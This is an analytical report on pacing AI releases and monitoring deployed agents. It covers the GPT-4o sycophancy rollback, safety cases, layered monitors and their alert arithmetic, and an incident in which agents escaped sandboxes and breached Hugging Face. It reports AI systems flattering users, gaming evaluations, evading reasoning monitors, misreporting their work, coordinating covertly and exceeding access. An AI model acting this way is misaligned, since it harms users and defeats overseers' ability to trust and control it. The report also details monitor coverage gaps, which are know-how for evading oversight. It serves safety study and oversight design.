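In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers were given six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but only days for o3, which was about to launch. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

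Two of the complaints concerned which models were tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had run its promised fine-tuning tests only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that staff tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development.

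OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

Automation is a fair answer to part of the criticism. A company that has built its tests for one model can run them on the next in much less time, and the six months may also have included time for fixing faults. But automation does not explain why the newer models were not given the fine-tuning tests. The reply about checkpoints depends on small changes to a model having small effects, and two weeks later OpenAI's own update to ChatGPT gave reason to doubt that they do.

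The anonymous accounts fit the dates that developers and testers have published. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected them for a number of releases:

| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks from first checkpoint to release |
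| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days, on two pre-release versions |

Each row covers one outside group, and a developer's own tests may run longer. These groups had between one and four weeks, and the 2026 case is near the lower end. GPT-5.6 followed a similar timetable. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that the US government cleared the model on 26 June 2026 and OpenAI released it on 9 July. Callahan adds that three outside evaluators had found evidence that the model reasoned about its tests and concealed its behaviour in them.

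### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published unusually full details of one release that went wrong. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI later acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

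OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. To update a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with a mixture of reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

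The update then went through the usual checks. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody had listed sycophancy as something to look for. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not yet produced a test that new versions had to pass.

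OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. It chose to launch because of the positive signals from trial users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The test results were weaker evidence than they looked. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would do well in both. The automated tests did not depend on user ratings, but they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Some of the expert testers sensed that something was wrong, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the users' reactions.

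The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Over the weekend staff watched usage and feedback, and users complained. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the harm. On Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

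The company published two postmortems within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised better training, wider testing by users before release and more control for users over the chatbot's personality. The second went further and examined why the review process had let the update through. It promised that OpenAI would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even on the strength of impressions and when A/B tests look good;
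- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes offer a version to volunteers first;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it changes who has to prove their case. In April, the update shipped because the doubters had no measurement to counter the trial results. Under the new rule, their doubts could be enough to hold it back.

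Neither postmortem lists a shortage of time as a cause, and the case does not prove that haste caused the fault. Another month of the same tests could have produced the same result. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what was bothering the testers. OpenAI also admitted that it had not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. Far more of them were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and flattery does more damage in such advice than in a recipe.

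### How many users a trial needs

OpenAI moved from a small trial to all its users in about two days. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the fault, but how much a developer learns from a slow rollout depends on how common the fault is and how easy it is to recognise.

Suppose a fault affects each user with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it affects at least one of *n* users is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*.

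| Share of users affected | Users needed for a 50% chance of one case | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 3,000,000 |

A trial with 3,000 users will probably reveal a fault that affects one user in 1,000, but it has only a 0.3% chance of revealing one that affects one in a million. In a service with 500 million users, the rarer fault would still affect about 500 people.

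Releasing a system in stages can spare most of the people a fault would otherwise affect. If a trial is large enough to have a 95% chance of producing at least one case, about three people on average will encounter the fault, however rare it is. If a full release would expose 500 people to the fault, and staff notice it immediately and stop the release after the trial, about 497 of them will never encounter it.

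Most people who encounter a fault do not report it. If one in 20 does, the trial has to be 20 times as large, so detecting a fault that affects one user in 1,000 takes 60,000 users instead of 3,000. About 60 of the 60,000 will have encountered the fault.

Faults are even harder to find when the complaints they cause resemble everyday ones. Suppose 1% of users complain in a normal week, and a fault raises this to 1.1%. That is again one extra case per 1,000 users, but no single complaint reveals the fault. The developer needs about 163,000 users on the new version and as many on the old one to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the rise from random variation by the usual statistical standard.

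Giving an update to more users does not make slow harms appear sooner. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot update to 1% of its users, then 10%, then 50%, then everyone, with a week between steps, so the rollout takes three weeks. If the updated chatbot's flattery takes two months to damage someone's judgement or friendships, the first cases will appear more than five weeks after the rollout ends, even if the first 1% included five million people.

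The trial also has to include the people at risk. Volunteers for an early version are often enthusiasts, who may differ from someone who turns to a chatbot during a crisis. A criminal may wait for the full release. The developer also has to measure the right thing. A larger A/B test of the GPT-4o update would have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed it, which would have strengthened OpenAI's argument for releasing it.

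### Whether frequent releases fail less

Many software engineers would argue that speed and reliability go together. Their main evidence comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that has surveyed technology workers for over a decade. Its surveys cover how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, what share of releases need immediate repair, and how quickly the team recovers. Year after year, the teams that released most often tended to report fewer failed releases and faster recovery.

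The pattern has exceptions. In DORA's 2024 survey, the fastest group reported that 5% of its releases failed, and the slowest group 40%. But the second-fastest group reported 20%, twice the rate of the third-fastest. A team with a lower failure rate can also have more failures if it releases more often. A team that releases every day and fails 5% of the time has about 18 failures a year, while one that releases monthly and fails 40% of the time has about five. The fast team is better off if it can repair each failure within an hour, as the fastest teams in the survey typically did.

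The answers are also self-reported, and they can't establish that releasing often prevents failures. Good automated tests may allow teams both to release often and to fail rarely. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people is another reason for caution, since it linked greater use of AI in writing software to both faster delivery and less stable software.

The usual explanation for DORA's main finding is that small changes are easier to understand, test and undo. This holds for much ordinary software, where a programmer who changes a website's refund page can usually work out which other pages might break. But retraining a model can change its answers on any subject, including subjects nobody thought to test. The GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked good alone, and OpenAI expected the update to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance.

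DORA's measures would also leave out much of what mattered in that case. They would count one failed release and a recovery within a few days, but not what the chatbot said to people over the weekend, which a rollback could not undo.

Small, frequent updates still have an advantage for AI models, because they leave fewer possible causes when something goes wrong. OpenAI bundled several changes into one update and could afterwards say only that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. Releasing them separately might have shown which one was responsible, provided that OpenAI had a test for sycophancy and waited long enough between releases to run it.

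### Making the schedule depend on evidence

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model can move from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on a model to behave well. It trains models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees use a model for practical work, the company depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding systems. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

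The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the online shop, the objective might be that the chatbot never promises a refund the shop does not allow. The argument could be that the chatbot copies the terms from a database and that a filter blocks any other promise. The evidence would come from the 210 saved questions and a week of attempts to trick the chatbot, and the scope would be the current refund terms. If the shop changes its terms, the case no longer applies and someone has to revise it before the next update.

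Setting out the argument helps other people find its gaps. For example, a reviewer can ask whether anyone tested the filter with a customer who writes in Spanish. The argument also gives a doubtful tester a specific claim to challenge, which OpenAI's testers lacked in April 2025.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on safety-critical industries, sketches a case covering two hazards: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Deceptive alignment is much harder to argue about, because good test results count for less if the model may be behaving well only when it detects a test.

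In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. But it called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

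A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing, so outside checks matter. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months, far longer than the test periods of 2025 and early 2026. They will examine specific claims, such as the claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.

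GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a review can move a launch date. In September 2026, OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's reasons were behavioural, as the 2025 promise allowed: the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the release of the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to nearly two months later.

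In OpenAI's tests, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the replacement performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed all this, strengthened some safeguards and released the model. Releasing it may have been reasonable, but outsiders could assess such decisions more easily if OpenAI stated before testing which results would stop a launch.

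## How continuous monitoring works and what it costs

A developer that releases a model with known weaknesses, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, needs a way to notice when those weaknesses cause trouble. Nobody can read everything the model does, because a popular service handles millions of conversations a day and a single agent can run hundreds of commands in an hour. Developers therefore monitor in stages. The system records all activity, and automatic checks that use little compute run on every record. Checks that use more compute then run on the flagged records, and people judge what remains.

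### From records to human judgement

The online shop could build such a chain for its chatbot. For every conversation, the system saves the text, the time, the chatbot's version and the refund terms it looked up. A simple program searches each reply for the word "refund" and flags those that do not mention 30 days. This costs almost nothing, but it also flags many harmless replies, such as an apology that a refund is taking longer than usual. An AI model then reads the flagged conversations and discards the harmless ones. An employee reads the few that remain and decides whether the chatbot made a wrong promise.

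A weakness early in the chain affects every later step. If the system did not save the chatbot's version, the employee can't tell which update caused the fault. If the program looks only for "refund", nobody will see a wrong promise worded as "we'll give you your money back".

The checks also run at different times. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement. Fast classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, screen a model's inputs and outputs while the user waits. Slower checks examine flagged conversations afterwards. Periodic reviews of the accumulated logs can find failures that the classifiers miss, such as a chatbot giving worse answers to customers who write in Spanish.

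By October 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents had four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The cheapest is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns while it works. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.

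If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events. It can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI explained that, for sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs and other records to determine whether to alert a person. Those logs are useful because they do not depend on the monitored agent's account of what it did.

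### Accuracy that fades

Before agents became common, people monitored AI systems largely for falling accuracy. A model trained on past data may do worse when new data differ, a problem called model drift. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspicious areas and estimates the probability of a bleed, and a doctor makes the diagnosis. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to admit older patients, the tool may become less accurate even though its software hasn't changed.

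Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among people who work at different speeds. A radiologist immediately corrects a wrong result for one patient. A system designer looks across many patients for signs of drift and may eventually retrain the tool. A compliance officer can use patient reports to insist on retraining.

Drift takes time to detect because the hospital has to collect enough cases. Suppose it sees 30 patients with bleeding each month and the tool normally misses 5% of them. After the new scanner arrives, the tool misses 15%. The average number of misses rises from 1.5 a month to 4.5, but the monthly count also varies by chance. If the hospital investigates whenever it counts five or more misses in a month, it will notice the fault after about two months on average and have a false alarm about once in five years. If it investigates at four misses instead, it will notice after about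 a month and a half, but it will have a false alarm about every 16 months.

Even this assumes someone establishes the correct diagnosis for every scan, including those the tool passed as clear. Otherwise a patient with a missed bleed looks the same in the records as a healthy one. A cheaper method is to track the share of scans the tool flags. A sudden change in that share is a reason to investigate, but it may only mean the hospital is treating different patients.

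A hospital expects its tool to make some errors and tracks how often they happen. An agent can do harm in a single session, for example by breaking into another company's computers, even if it behaved well in the previous million. Monitors for agents therefore have to judge each session individually. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says they should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. It defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

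### Four measures of a monitor

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of all sessions that the monitor examines |
| Detection rate | The share of bad sessions it flags, among those it examines |
| False-alert rate | The share of good sessions it flags, among those it examines |
| Delay | The time between a bad action and the moment a person looks at the alert |

The share of bad sessions a monitor catches depends on its coverage multiplied by its detection rate. A monitor that examines 80% of sessions and flags 90% of the bad ones among them catches 72% of all bad sessions, provided that bad sessions are equally common in the part it does not examine. They may not be, because developers usually leave out work they consider less risky and can be wrong about the risk. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their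 reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. The attack on Hugging Face began in cybersecurity tests on which, as OpenAI later acknowledged, its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, so even a perfect detector would have missed it. In October 2026, METR, an outside tester, estimated that OpenAI's system could check only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

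The detection rate is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody knows how many bad sessions a monitor has missed. When the UK's AISI built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests, it checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but still treated the monitor's count as a minimum. Those examples may also be the more obvious ones, which would make the monitor look better than it is. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models are becoming more difficult to monitor, so detection may get harder.

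Developers can also estimate how well monitoring detects failures by replaying a known one. OpenAI ran the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment. In the original incident, the breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after the agents left. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had rebuilt its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect a different kind of failure.

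A live case from September 2026 is better evidence on delay. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection to it. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The acceptable delay depends on how fast harm can follow. Eighteen minutes is quick if an attack takes 30 hours, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which takes seconds. Only a check that runs before the action can prevent the deletion, and it makes the agent wait at every step.

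### Why most alerts are false

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents run ten million sessions a month, and one in 100,000 is bad, or 100 in total. A monitor that examines every session, flags 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones would produce 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

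If *p* is the share of sessions that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alert rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the example, the share of alerts that are real is 0.00001 × 0.9 / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001), or about 0.9%.

Suppose an employee needs 15 minutes to judge an alert and spends six hours a day on this, 21 days a month. The developer then needs 20 full-time employees, each of whom will see a real case about once a week. The developer could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more of the bad sessions.

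Adding a second layer works much better. Suppose an AI reviewer reads every flagged session, keeps 90% of the real cases and discards 99% of the false ones. People then receive 81 real alerts and 100 false ones, which one person could review in less than half their working time.

| Monitor | Real alerts a month | False alerts a month | Share that are real | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (*d* = 90%, *f* = 0.1%) | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 20 |
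| One layer, more sensitive (*d* = 99%, *f* = 1%) | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| One layer, less sensitive (*d* = 50%, *f* = 0.01%) | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 2 |
| Two layers | 81 | 100 | 45% | 0.4 |

The second layer also saves computing power. Running a careful AI reviewer on ten million sessions would take a lot of it, but here the reviewer reads only about 10,000. However, the reviewer wrongly discards nine bad sessions a month, so the developer misses 19 instead of 10.

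The calculation is optimistic if both layers tend to make the same mistakes. The first program has already flagged every session that reaches the reviewer, so the harmless ones may be unusually hard to recognise. If the reviewer discards only 90% of the false alerts, staff receive about 1,080 alerts a month, which take two people to handle. About 7.5% of those alerts are real.

OpenAI's probes can also miss misbehaviour, so it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. In the example, the probes miss ten bad sessions a month, and the sample has about a 40% chance of containing at least one of them. The sample is much more useful if the probes cannot detect some new kind of misbehaviour. If that occurred in one session in 10,000, the sample would contain about 50 cases a month. But the reviewer would have to check another 500,000 sessions a month, and if it wrongly flagged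 1% of them, people would receive 5,000 more false alerts. A developer that samples this heavily needs something like OpenAI's investigating agent between the reviewer and its staff.

Under the formula, an alert also becomes less likely to be real as developers make their models safer. If only one session in a million is bad, the original single layer produces nine real alerts a month and the same 10,000 false ones. An alert is then only a tenth as likely to be real as before, even though the monitor has not changed.

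### Alert fatigue

People who have dismissed a hundred false alerts in a row tend to give the next one less attention. The arithmetic above doesn't include this effect, which is called alert fatigue. If it leads the 20 employees to dismiss half of the real alerts, the developer catches only 45 of the 90 bad sessions the monitor flags each month.

Human reviewers make mistakes even without such a workload. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which people overseeing AI systems missed wrong outputs, failed to intervene effectively or introduced their own errors. They warn that badly designed oversight can make reviewers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. An employee who has 24 alerts to clear in a day and no authority to stop an agent is in roughly that position.

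Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review how sensitive their monitors are, with limits on delay that fit the risk. They leave open how to do this when models and threats change quickly. Developers can check whether staff are still paying attention by mixing known bad sessions into the alerts and counting how many the staff catch. Airports test their luggage screeners the same way, using images of weapons.

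### What OpenAI has reported

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, which is few enough for a small team to read properly. Even if every one of those alerts was false, the false-alarm rate at that severity was at most 0.01% of sessions, a tenth of the rate in the example above. The figures don't show how many bad sessions the monitor missed, and it could have missed nearly all of them.

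OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the broader monitoring system the company built in response to the Hugging Face incident. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 7 August it concluded that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, and it extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools.

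In this system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to increasingly powerful and costly automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first detecting the activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which then have their own deadline to decide what to do.

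The 30-minute target doesn't count the time before the system detects the activity. In October, OpenAI's AI reviewer checked the most advanced training runs and internal coding work at the end of each turn (a stretch of work between two instructions) and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work to free up memory. A single turn can last a long time. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

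Coverage has continued to grow. In November, OpenAI wrote that it monitored its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. It has published much less about detection and false-alert rates, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with real numbers.

### Problems that people notice first

Users and engineers still find many of the faults that monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Microsoft counts any disruption of a service as an incident, however minor, and most of those in the records had a fairly low impact. Among the severe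 incidents that the study examined closely, about half involved poor performance and just over a third involved failed deployments.

Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of service. Microsoft also used a narrower range of monitors for them, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. Users often reported a model's bad answers. A monitor that tracks only errors and response times won't detect a bad answer that arrives quickly and without an error.

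The monitors' real detection rate was probably lower than these figures indicate, because the records omit incidents that neither a monitor nor a person noticed. The data also predate today's agents, and Microsoft's monitoring has presumably improved since.

In the generative AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. These percentages are shares of alerts, whereas the false-alert rate in the worked example is a share of good sessions. In that example, a false-alert rate of 0.1% meant that 99% of the alerts were false. Microsoft's monitors could keep the share of false alerts much lower because they watched for more conspicuous events, such as more than 4% of requests failing within an hour.

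Because users notice things that monitors don't, a company needs a way for them to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers for this and other kinds of monitoring after release:

| Practice | Clearly described | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Payments to outsiders who find faults | 8 | 2 | 1 |
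| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of the model's outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Tracing of outputs or use in other companies' products | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Sidhu and colleagues note that a company may do more than its framework mentions. OpenAI's framework, for example, counts as vague on monitoring outputs, although the company had already described its coding monitor elsewhere. Other companies may do less than their frameworks mention. The survey also recorded only whether a policy mentions a practice, so a company that examines 1% of its model's outputs could score the same as one that examines them all.

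Few of the frameworks address models used in other companies' products, where the developer may see only part of what happens. If the online shop builds its chatbot on another company's model, the model's developer may see the conversations but not the refund disputes that follow. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, add that coverage is hardest to achieve when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then run the model on their own computers.

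### The price in computing power

OpenAI estimates that its August system adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors, which is the computing a model needs to produce its outputs. The figure varies a lot between kinds of work. Reinforcement learning also uses computing to adjust the model afterwards, so monitoring adds less than 20% to the computing for a whole training run.

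The overhead matters because even the richest developers have a limited number of chips, and monitoring uses chips that could otherwise train the next model, run researchers' experiments or answer customers. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 equal-sized experiments that use only inference, and monitoring an experiment adds 20% to the computing it needs. The company can run only 83 experiments if it monitors all of them, or 94 if it monitors 30% of them.

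OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and that customers would not pay for it. OpenAI therefore has to take the computing from other uses or buy more. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

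A developer can reduce the cost in several ways, but most weaken the monitoring. Examining a random half of the sessions halves both the bill and the number of bad sessions caught. A smaller AI reviewer is cheaper but probably misses more. Relying on a cheap first layer saves the most, as the worked example showed, but OpenAI skips this layer for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding traffic, sending them straight to the AI reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes.

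Staffing is another cost. A 30-minute target also applies at night and on weekends, so a company needs someone on duty at all hours. That takes at least five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. Having a specialist each in safety, security and research on duty at all times takes about 15.

As in the race model, rivals that monitor less gain an advantage. OpenAI accepts that its safety requirements as a whole delay its releases. But monitoring also offsets some of its cost. When a model learns to cheat on its practice tasks, the computing used to train it is wasted, and a monitor that catches the cheating early lets researchers correct the scoring before the run ends.

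Stein and colleagues ask who should pay for monitoring after release. They warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right, and that independent groups need money and access. A company that finds more problems may face more bad publicity and work, so it has little reason to spend another million dollars to raise its detection rate.

### Privacy

Monitoring customers also means reading what they write. People share medical details, business plans and family quarrels with chatbots, and Stein and colleagues note that users expect this information to stay private. Monitoring a developer's own coding agents raises fewer privacy problems, since most of the material belongs to the company.

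The layers also reduce how many customer sessions employees read. In the worked example, employees read about 180 sessions a month with the second layer and about 10,000 without it, and nearly all of the extra sessions are innocent. But software still scans all ten million sessions, and some customers will object to that even if no person sees their words.

Investigators reconstructing a failure want the full conversation, every action the agent took and the permissions it had. This conflicts with protecting users, for which a company should store as little as possible and delete it soon. If the shop deletes its chatbot's logs after 30 days and a customer complains about a refund after 60, the reviewers will have no logs to examine.

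A company can replace names with codes or keep only totals, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can still recover sensitive information from such data. Totals also don't show what the chatbot promised a particular customer. A compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep flagged ones longer, with tighter limits on access. This keeps the records of failures that the monitor catches, but if a customer is the first to notice a fault, the company has probably already deleted the conversation that would explain it.

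## From a warning to a decision to stop

A monitor can raise an alert, but the harm continues until someone stops the system that is causing it. The time a fault runs has four parts. A monitor or a person has to detect it, staff have to understand what they are seeing, somebody with authority has to decide what to do, and engineers have to carry out the decision. If harm builds up at a steady rate *r*, then:

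total harm = *r* × (time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose the online shop's chatbot makes one wrong promise an hour. The shop notices after 90 hours and takes four more to find the cause. It then waits five hours for a travelling manager to approve the rollback, which takes another hour. By then, customers have received 100 wrong promises. Saving an hour at any stage prevents one wrong promise, so the shop should work first on detection, where it can save the most hours. If a better monitor notices the fault after ten hours, the total falls to 20 wrong promises. The wait for the manager then makes up 25% of the delay, up from 5%.

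Harm from agents often speeds up. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level control in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. An hour's delay does more harm late in such an attack than at the start. Halting the agents doesn't end all of the harm, because a stolen password works until its owner changes it.

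### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, more than six weeks after the first warning. They had been using a shared software service inside OpenAI to leave each other notes and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence below, with times in UTC.

| Date | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
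|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced this to a test of hacking skills and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and began to rebuild it |
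| 7 July | The known weakness was closed | Restarted the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | At 12:03, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Passwords and other credentials that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
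| 21 July | Its own models were responsible | Disclosed the incident publicly |

The on-call staff on 27 June had most of the facts right. They had found that agents in a hacking test were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons for letting the test continue. One likely reason is that the models' task was to hack, so signs of hacking had an innocent explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the episode among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

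Stopping the test that day would have shortened the agents' control of the service, which lasted until 5 July, but it might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents that broke in were working after the restart on 7 July and used a different weakness. Within two days, OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, withdrawn the agents' shared password and informed the software's maker. But these measures did not stop the agents from looking for new routes, and shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. A longer stop on 5 July, during which someone looked for other ways out, would probably have helped more than a short one on 27 June.

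### Why one team's knowledge did not reach the others

By 5 July, at least two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled that day's incident did not know it existed or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had a broken service and evidence of a break-in, which looked like a problem that a security fix would solve. They might have hesitated to restart the tests if they had known that agents had been cooperating without permission, and getting online, since May.

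According to OpenAI's technical report, part of the explanation is that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it can take specialists from several teams. A researcher who sees an agent leave a note may consider it a curious case of cheating, which is common in training. A security engineer who sees the same agent probe the network may consider it a side effect of the test. Both then have a reason to close the matter and no clear reason to contact each other.

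The company also lacked precise rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams had to respond, and who could stop a run or approve its restart. It has since promised such rules. They should cover employees' observations as well as automatic alerts, because the warning in late May came from people.

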